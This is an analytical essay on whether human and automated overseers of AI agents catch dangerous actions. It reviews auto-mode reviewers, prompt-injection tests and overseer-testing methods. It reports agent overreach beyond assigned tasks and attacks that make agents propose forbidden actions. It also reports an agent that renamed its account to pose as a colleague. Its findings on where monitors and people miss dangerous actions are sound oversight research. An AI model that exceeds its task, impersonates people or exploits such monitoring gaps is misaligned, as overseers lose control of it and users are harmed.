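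In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The person who gave the instruction has an advantage over the model in such cases, because they know what they meant. The study with paid testers was unlikely to reveal this advantage, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for.

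Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people had caught at least some real overreach. The refused actions may include some of the nine that the software missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those nine an employee had refused, though that number would be a better guide than the six in the later study to how much a person catches beyond what the software does.

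Anthropic's March article still warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August article advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results, because reading one important change closely is different from answering the sixtieth prompt of the day. But neither article measures how many dangerous changes a careful person stops.

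### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the automated reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as web pages. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so there was almost nothing for the reviewer to catch. Automated review made a clearer difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of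 that review. Neither company's test included people approving actions, so neither shows what a person would have added.

Independent researchers can't examine Anthropic's reviewer separately because it is available only as part of Claude Code and Anthropic has not released its source code. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, therefore measures it inside Claude Code.

An independent experiment on everyday tasks found a much smaller gap between people and software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, a model reviewed the actions for a second group, and a third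 group set rules in advance. The results imply that people reviewing each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, the model stopped about 54%, and the rules stopped about 40%. The difference between the people and the model could easily be due to chance.

Several things may explain why these people stopped so much more than the 1,053 testers. They had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The prompts described the consequences in everyday language. Participants judged examples of each kind of action before starting. Yan based the automated review on real products but did not test auto mode itself, so we can infer little from the 54% about how auto mode would have done.

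The group with rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They saw fewer prompts than people who were asked about every action, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved more of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

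Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned task, but a participant might have been happy for the agent to do it.

### Refusals and interruptions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and users see far fewer plans than permission requests, which may make problems easier to notice.

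However, a user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind, left something out of the request or prefer another approach, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Plans also involve more choices than single commands, so people may have more to disagree with even if they are no better at spotting danger. A blind review of both the refused and the accepted plans could show whether people judge plans better than commands.

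Interruptions raise the same problem, because not all of them reverse a wrong decision. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people completed 400 tasks with an agent that used websites for them. They sometimes stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop, but they also did so to express a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, or to operate a menu that the agent couldn't handle.

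Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a much larger study, reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

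Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the increase has a simpler explanation. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. People who go on to use the product hundreds of times may also have worked differently from the start.

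Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The first two groups probably contain many catches, but the last three contain few. Like any override rate, the 9% doesn't measure how often users were right to step in.

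In a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read code carefully may therefore still approve permission requests without reading them closely. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

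Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey is based on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general.

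When asked why they stepped in, 65% of the developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Much of what people contribute may therefore be keeping the agent on the right task, and a test with planted dangerous commands doesn't measure that.

### Confident people who miss defects

Overseers often can't tell that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

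They were usually confident when they failed to fix the defect. In 34 of these 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. *Behavioural* oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. *Effective* oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. The 71 cases show how someone can do a lot of checking without being effective:

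| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would never reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

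Many approvers relied on the automatic checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed did too, treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

Participants who found the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. This doesn't prove that slowing down helps, since fixing a defect also takes time. Skill probably mattered, because the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, although both groups were small.

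Feedback may have helped participants fix more silent defects. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognised more of the defects. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone received feedback. An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the 11 later cases came from only six people.

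The agent alone would have delivered all 71 defects, so every fix was due to the people overseeing it. The results can't be applied directly to other work, because the share that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A dangerous command also differs from a defect in a short program because it may do damage before anyone reviews the result.

### Checking what a web agent did

People did better when they had time to check a finished task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people find errors in a Microsoft web agent's record of its work, which lists each step and includes screenshots. In an early study, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. It got ten of 12 attempts wrong even though people were supervising. In six, it couldn't find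 the price of a child's ticket and guessed, and only three of the participants noticed.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both displays to check the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 72.9% correctly with the old display and 77.1% with the new one.

The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The new display cut the average time to correctly spot an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But it also raised people's average confidence when they missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

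Even so, the participants were useful overseers. They caught 54% of the errors and rejected hardly any good answers. But they could search the web, and many repeated parts of the task themselves. Few people would do that in everyday use, since the agent is supposed to save them the work. Users who reject a wrong answer also still need to find the right one.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by pre-ticking a box to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, now an old agent, on eight others. People overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 kinds tested, equally often for four, and less often for two.

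Measuring what the overseers added requires a comparison with Operator alone, which avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. In those five, the outcome depended on the person:

| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
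| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |

Whether the overseers did better than the agent alone depends on what it would have done if nobody had answered. If it would have carried on and accepted the manipulation, the overseers prevented this in about half of the cases. If it would have waited indefinitely, it would never have finished the task, but it would also have accepted nothing, so the overseers could only make the user less safe by approving.

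The participants watched recordings of Operator and could approve its actions by letting the video play or reject them by skipping ahead. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed. Tang and colleagues count this as success, but the user would still not have the product they wanted. Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and in 59% of those they did alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had chosen.

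## Can an overseer who lowers average accuracy still be worth having?

An overseer who makes a system less accurate on average can still be worth having if they stop rare errors that cause enormous harm, or errors that every other check misses. An overseer may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people someone to hold responsible. Critics reply that organisations often assume these benefits without evidence, and that an ineffective overseer can also cause harm.

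### One disaster against many small mistakes

Average accuracy counts a catastrophe as a single wrong decision. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a year, and adding an overseer results in 100,000 more ordinary mistakes. About once a year, the system makes a decision that does as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes. An overseer who stops one in ten of these disasters prevents as much harm as the extra mistakes cause, and one who stops half of them is well worth having.

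If the overseer's overrides also cause one disaster every five years, the overseer has to prevent 30% of the system's disasters to break even, rather than 10%.

Operators made an emergency worse at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident. A blockage in the cooling system made the reactor shut down automatically, but then a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off backup pumps that the safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

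The automated system had information about the water level that the control room didn't display directly, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. With a better display, they might have helped, so the accident doesn't show that operators are useless in emergencies. But they were there to deal with emergencies, and their override made this one much worse.

An overseer's record on ordinary decisions is a poor guide to how they would handle a disaster, and real disasters are too rare to measure their handling of them directly. In the example above, an overseer who stops 10% of disasters has a 35% chance of stopping none of the first ten, so even a decade of records might not distinguish them from one who never stops any. Waymo's study of its test drivers had the same problem.

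The possibility of a disaster also doesn't justify involving the overseer in every decision. If the 100,000 extra mistakes come from routine decisions, the organisation could let the system make those alone and involve the overseer only when a mistake could do great harm. To do that, it has to know in advance which decisions are dangerous.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

An overseer with a mediocre record may still catch errors that other checks miss. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% (10% × 10%) if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same errors.

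Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checks that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* ("rho") is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The table applies the formula to a first check that misses 10% of errors:

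| Second check | Misses by itself | Correlation with the first | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with unrelated misses | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Less accurate, with unrelated misses | 30% | 0 | 3% |
| Accurate, with similar blind spots | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| Inattentive, with unrelated misses | 86% | 0 | 8.6% |
| Accurate, with identical blind spots | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A fairly careless overseer can catch more of the errors that the first check misses than a careful one who tends to miss the same ones. But adding a second check also blocks more sound actions. If either check can stop an action, and each independently blocks 2% of sound actions, together they block almost 4%.

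### Do models share blind spots?

An automated reviewer built like the agent it checks may miss the same dangers. Choosing a reviewer from another model family made little difference in an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and used two kinds of simple classifier, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity.

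With one kind of probe, two models' errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within a family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With the other kind, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9% versus 8.4%). It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

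The models judged fixed claims without reasoning first. A real reviewer examines what another model has done, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated in that case.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted that every model would fail on only about 2%. Testing models two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. The 5.2% is uncertain because it is based on 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

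Models often agree on the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

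These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to spot dangerous commands. The results give good reason to doubt that two automated reviewers are independent, but a company can't use them to estimate how many dangerous actions its own reviewers would both miss.

### Do people and models?

There is less evidence on whether people and models miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated reviewer. The published totals imply a correlation of 0.09 between the two sets of misses. This is not negligible, because the miss rates differed so much that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.14.

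The overlap was still the smaller problem, because the testers stopped few dangerous commands of any kind. They stopped six of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. In Yan's experiment, people stopped 60% of overreach. A tester who stopped dangerous commands at that rate, and whose misses were unrelated to the reviewer's, would have stopped about 70 of the 116.

Humans and AI made different errors in the medical research described by the Max Planck Society, but often made the same ones in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. Their errors probably overlap least when the person has information the model lacks.

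### Someone to answer for the decision

People may want a human involved even if that person corrects no errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* says they expect a human to explain a decision, listen to objections and take responsibility if something goes wrong. It criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting these purposes. A defendant whom a judge sends to jail may value the chance to argue with someone who can change the decision, even if such arguments don't make decisions more accurate on average.

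That chance doesn't require a person to review every decision, because an appeals reviewer could hear only the contested ones. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that appeals burden people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Having a person decide from the start would avoid that burden but could lead to more mistakes.

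Others want human control for democratic reasons. On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants countries to agree on four guardrails during its G20 presidency. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the wrong hands.

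The evidence on AI agents gives reason to doubt that people can notice a failing system and step in. That evidence doesn't settle whether elected governments should decide what AI may do, because that depends on who has the right to decide, and a system doesn't acquire that right by being accurate.

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. The principle doesn't obviously require a person to approve every bail decision or computer command. A parliament could set limits on a system and keep the power to withdraw it, while letting it make routine decisions alone.

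### Rules that excuse a bad system

Green argues that requiring an overseer can make a flawed system easier to adopt. Of the 41 policy documents in the study, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies promise. As a result, the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security, and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

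In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

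In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the software.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight could do harm, because it would make an unjust system harder to oppose. Whether it would do harm depends on which systems are unjust. People who think the police should never use facial recognition would regret anything that made it more acceptable, but those who object only to false matches would welcome an overseer who caught them.

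The factual part of Green's argument is too sweeping. The Dane County judge did better than the risk-assessment tool under many weightings of the errors, and planners at three manufacturers improved their software's forecasts. The cases of false security are also only examples, so they don't show how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems.

But Green's proposal can stand even if some overseers succeed, and it doesn't call for removing them. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. This approval would give the public a say over the system itself, which a clerk who can override its decisions can't provide. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval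 for surveillance technology.

False assurance can affect patients as well as officials. In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic software, but only one has doctors review the output. In studies, people are consistently more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, so patients may trust the hospital with doctor review more, even if its diagnoses are no better, and might then be less likely to seek a second opinion.

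### Blame without control

An overseer can take the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the overseer protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

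The driver may well deserve some blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a job that people can do badly even when they are watching the road, as the test-track experiment showed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine. Elish notes that the public heard about those accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her cases show that misplaced blame happens, especially right after a dramatic accident, but not how common it is.

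They also weaken the argument that an overseer provides accountability. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had a real chance to change it. Otherwise, blaming them makes it easier for the people who designed or bought the system to avoid scrutiny.

### Losing the skill to intervene

Supervising a machine may also make people worse at supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it and pay less attention to the details. They are then least prepared for rare emergencies, when they are needed most.

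Air France flight 447 is a possible example. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to Elish, the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which pilots monitor more than they fly. Lost or undeveloped skills may have contributed. Confusing alarms also contributed, as did controls that didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The autopilot had switched itself off before the pilots took over, so removing them would not have saved the flight.

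Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward reports that sound confident and are easy to skim. The agents will then produce more such reports, making errors harder to notice.

There is still little evidence that people who oversee agents suffer a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into earlier automation, users' accounts of losing concentration, and early studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. They don't cite a study that followed the same overseers for months to see whether they caught fewer dangerous actions. The decline in Anthropic's test happened within a single session, so tiredness or habit is a more likely cause than lost skill.

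One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent acts and requires them to keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Both points are plausible, but only long-term studies can show whether overseers get better or worse with experience.

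If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the case for keeping someone on standby for a rare disaster gets weaker with every uneventful year. This doesn't justify removing the person, because someone who stopped doing the work altogether would also lose the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.

### Which disputes can measurement settle?

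Most of these arguments combine a factual claim with a judgement about what matters:

| Dispute | What researchers could measure | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters | How many simulated disasters the overseer stops, and how many they cause | How much everyday harm is acceptable to prevent a disaster |
| Shared blind spots | How many errors get past both checks | How much delay and cost an extra catch is worth |
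| Blame | Whether a competent person in the same position could have prevented the harm | Who ought to answer for it |
| The right to contest a decision | Whether people with good cases appeal and win | Whether people are owed a human hearing even if it leads to more errors |
| Legitimising flawed systems | Whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems | Which systems would be unjust even if they were accurate |
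| Loss of skill | Whether overseers catch fewer errors after months of supervising | Whether human skill is worth preserving for its own sake |
| Democratic control | Whether officials can stop a system in practice | Who should decide what AI may do |

Measurement still matters in disputes about values, because it can show what harm results from following a principle. Suppose a benefits office has staff decide all 10,000 claims instead of using software, and this leads to 100 more wrongful refusals. No experiment can determine whether having a human decide justifies the extra refusals, but a trial could test whether the office can avoid most of them by letting the software decide first and guaranteeing a human hearing to anyone it turns down.

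## How should the overseer of an AI agent be tested?

The clearest way to test the overseer of an AI agent is to run the agent on the same kinds of task alone, with a person, with an automated reviewer, and with both. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers came close to this, but it didn't report how often the testers blocked sound actions.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | The harm that occurs and the work that gets done when nobody steps in |
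| Agent and person | What the person contributes as the only check |
| Agent and automated reviewer | What the software contributes as the only check |
| Agent, reviewer and person | What the person adds to the software, compared with the run that has only the reviewer |

The test should include a run with the agent alone, because a dangerous action does not always cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 120 runs in which an attacker tried to mislead a small agent. The agent proposed a forbidden action in 58 runs, but a forbidden effect occurred in only 52. An overseer who stopped the agent in all 58 would have prevented 52 harmful outcomes.

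### Setting up the test

A company could set up the four runs like this:

1. Collect tasks from the agent's real work, and copy the systems it uses so that no mistake reaches a real customer or database.
2. Plant dangerous actions among the ordinary ones, at random points in each session. If the difficult ones came late, people would seem to tire even if they didn't. Include some that would do serious harm and some that look routine.
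3. Have experts label every action as sound or dangerous and grade the harm it could do, without seeing what any overseer decided.
4. Assign people and tasks to the runs at random. Nobody should get the same task twice, because they might remember the planted action.
5. Record the actions that go ahead as well as those that the overseer stops. Note what the overseer saw, how long they took and what the agent did next.

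The last step matters because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a list of approvals and refusals cannot show whether anyone checked the work before approving it.

Some planted actions should be dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks safe because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Participants who could read a full log of the agent's steps approved 29 of 80 such requests (36%), compared with 10 of 40 requests that were obviously forbidden (25%). The difference could be due to chance, but a test that used only obvious dangers would probably overstate how often overseers catch dangerous actions.

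In the run with both checks, the person could see every action, only those the reviewer has allowed, or only those it has blocked. A person who can release blocked actions may correct some of the reviewer's mistakes, but may also release dangerous actions that it was right to block. The test should copy whichever arrangement the company plans to use.

### Repeating a run with and without the override

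Researchers can often test whether overriding a software agent was the better decision by trying both options. They save the state of the system just before the override, let the agent continue with the override, then restore the saved state and let the agent continue without it. This test is impossible for decisions about defendants, because the same person can't be both released and kept in jail.

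Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with agents that handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. They restored the shop to its earlier state by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matched exactly. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so they continued five times with the replacement action and five times with the original one:

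effect of the override = success rate with it − success rate without it

In one case, an agent's email to a customer about compensation for late deliveries was incomplete. When another model replaced the email, the agent completed the task in all five reruns, compared with one of five with the original email. A different model overrode the agent one step earlier by changing a refund. None of those reruns succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

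Testing an overseer requires reruns without an override, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try, and the overseer would otherwise get credit for that recovery. Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at random steps with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

They also had five AI models supervise 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run and wasn't told how the run had ended. The best supervisor intervened in 59 of the failed runs and two of the successful ones. Another intervened in eight of the successful runs, but this did no measurable harm, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. A needless override therefore doesn't always make a successful run fail, and rerunning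 the task shows which ones do. The supervisors were models, so these results don't show how well people would do, but the same procedure would work with people.

The test should take place while the agent is working, because someone who can explain a failure afterwards might not have stopped it at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agent's success rate by about 45 points when it knew that a run had failed and could choose where to correct it, but by only 31 points when it supervised the same runs live.

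#### Checking that the replay is accurate

A saved state can omit something that affects the run, even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring this position removed all the differences.

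The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of an AI model, and it doesn't show how much such a fault would change an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first restoring a run without any changes and measuring how well it matches the original. Averaging more reruns can't replace this check. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging reduces random variation but generally leaves a systematic error in place.

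Researchers should compare how the original and altered runs end, because their steps soon stop matching. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first choice of action and found that the original and altered runs chose the same next action only 28% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accordingly treats the result of an intervention as a range of outcomes with a confidence interval.

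An overseer can sometimes be tested without rerunning the agent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *READY or Not* that saved runs are enough if a person only accepts or reviews finished work, since the review can't change what the agent has already done. If the person steps in partway through, the agent has to run again, and the overseer has to take part in the new run because it may require different decisions later on.

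### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harm averted per 1,000 actions | Harm without the overseer minus harm with them, for every 1,000 actions the agent proposes |
| Harm averted per hour of review | The same difference, divided by the hours people spent overseeing |
| Catch rate by severity | The share of dangerous actions stopped, separately for minor, serious and catastrophic ones |
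| Wrong-block rate | The share of sound actions stopped |
| Marginal catches | Dangerous actions that the person stops and the automated reviewer allows |
| Errors the person introduces | Dangerous actions they release, wrong corrections they make and false information they give the agent |
| Time to stop | Minutes and actions between the agent's first wrong step and the moment the overseer stops it |
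| Change over a session | Catch rate and wrong-block rate early and late in each person's session |

The measure of harm averted should subtract any harm that the overseer causes, so it can be negative. The company should also report how much work the agent finishes. In Hossain and colleagues' test, automatic blocking cut the number of runs with a forbidden effect from 52 to six, but it also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100, out of 120.

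A test of an overseer should report both the share of malicious requests the overseer stops and the share of legitimate requests they wrongly block. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, with half of the requests malicious. People who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the malicious requests and 8% of the legitimate ones. Those who saw a display that linked the request to the agent's earlier steps stopped 76% of the malicious requests and 14% of the legitimate ones. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds for those who saw the conventional prompt.

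Tests of an overseer should count preparation as part of review time. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance answered fewer prompts, but they didn't reliably save time overall once Yan counted the time they spent setting the rules.

Time to stop is harder to measure, because an agent's mistake may not be visible until much later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. Half of the errors had occurred by the time the run was 18% complete, and the median delay between an error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it.

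An alarm should also count as a catch only if it prevents the harm. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of these runs, but no response removed the error. Stopping the agent may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues describe another run in which an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Stopping it after ten turns would have saved time but left the account with the wrong name.

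### A worked example

Suppose an agent being tested proposes 2,000 actions, 200 of them dangerous. In the run that uses both an automated reviewer and a person, the person sees only the actions the reviewer has allowed.

| Run | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 200 | Sound actions wrongly blocked, out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 0 |
| Agent and person | 70 | 36 |
| Agent and automated reviewer | 170 | 9 |
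| Agent, reviewer and person | 176 | 44 |

The person looks well worth having as the only check. When added to the reviewer, the person catches only six more dangerous actions and blocks 35 more safe ones. Ignoring review time, adding the person is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than 5.8 times (35 ÷ 6) as much harm as blocking a safe one.

But one action in ten was dangerous in the test. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous in real use, a million actions include 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 sound ones. At the rates from the test, the person would stop an extra 3% of the dangerous actions (6 of 200 in the test), which is 30. They would also block an extra 1.94% of the sound ones (35 of 1,800 in the test), or about 19,400. A dangerous action would therefore have to do about 650 times as much harm as a wrong block for the person to prevent more harm than they cause.

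There is a shortcut for this correction:

real break-even ratio = test break-even ratio × (sound actions per dangerous one in real use ÷ sound actions per dangerous one in the test)

Here, that is 5.83 × (999 ÷ 9), or about 650. The automated reviewer's ratio also rises, from 0.05 to 5.9, but remains about 1/110 of the person's.

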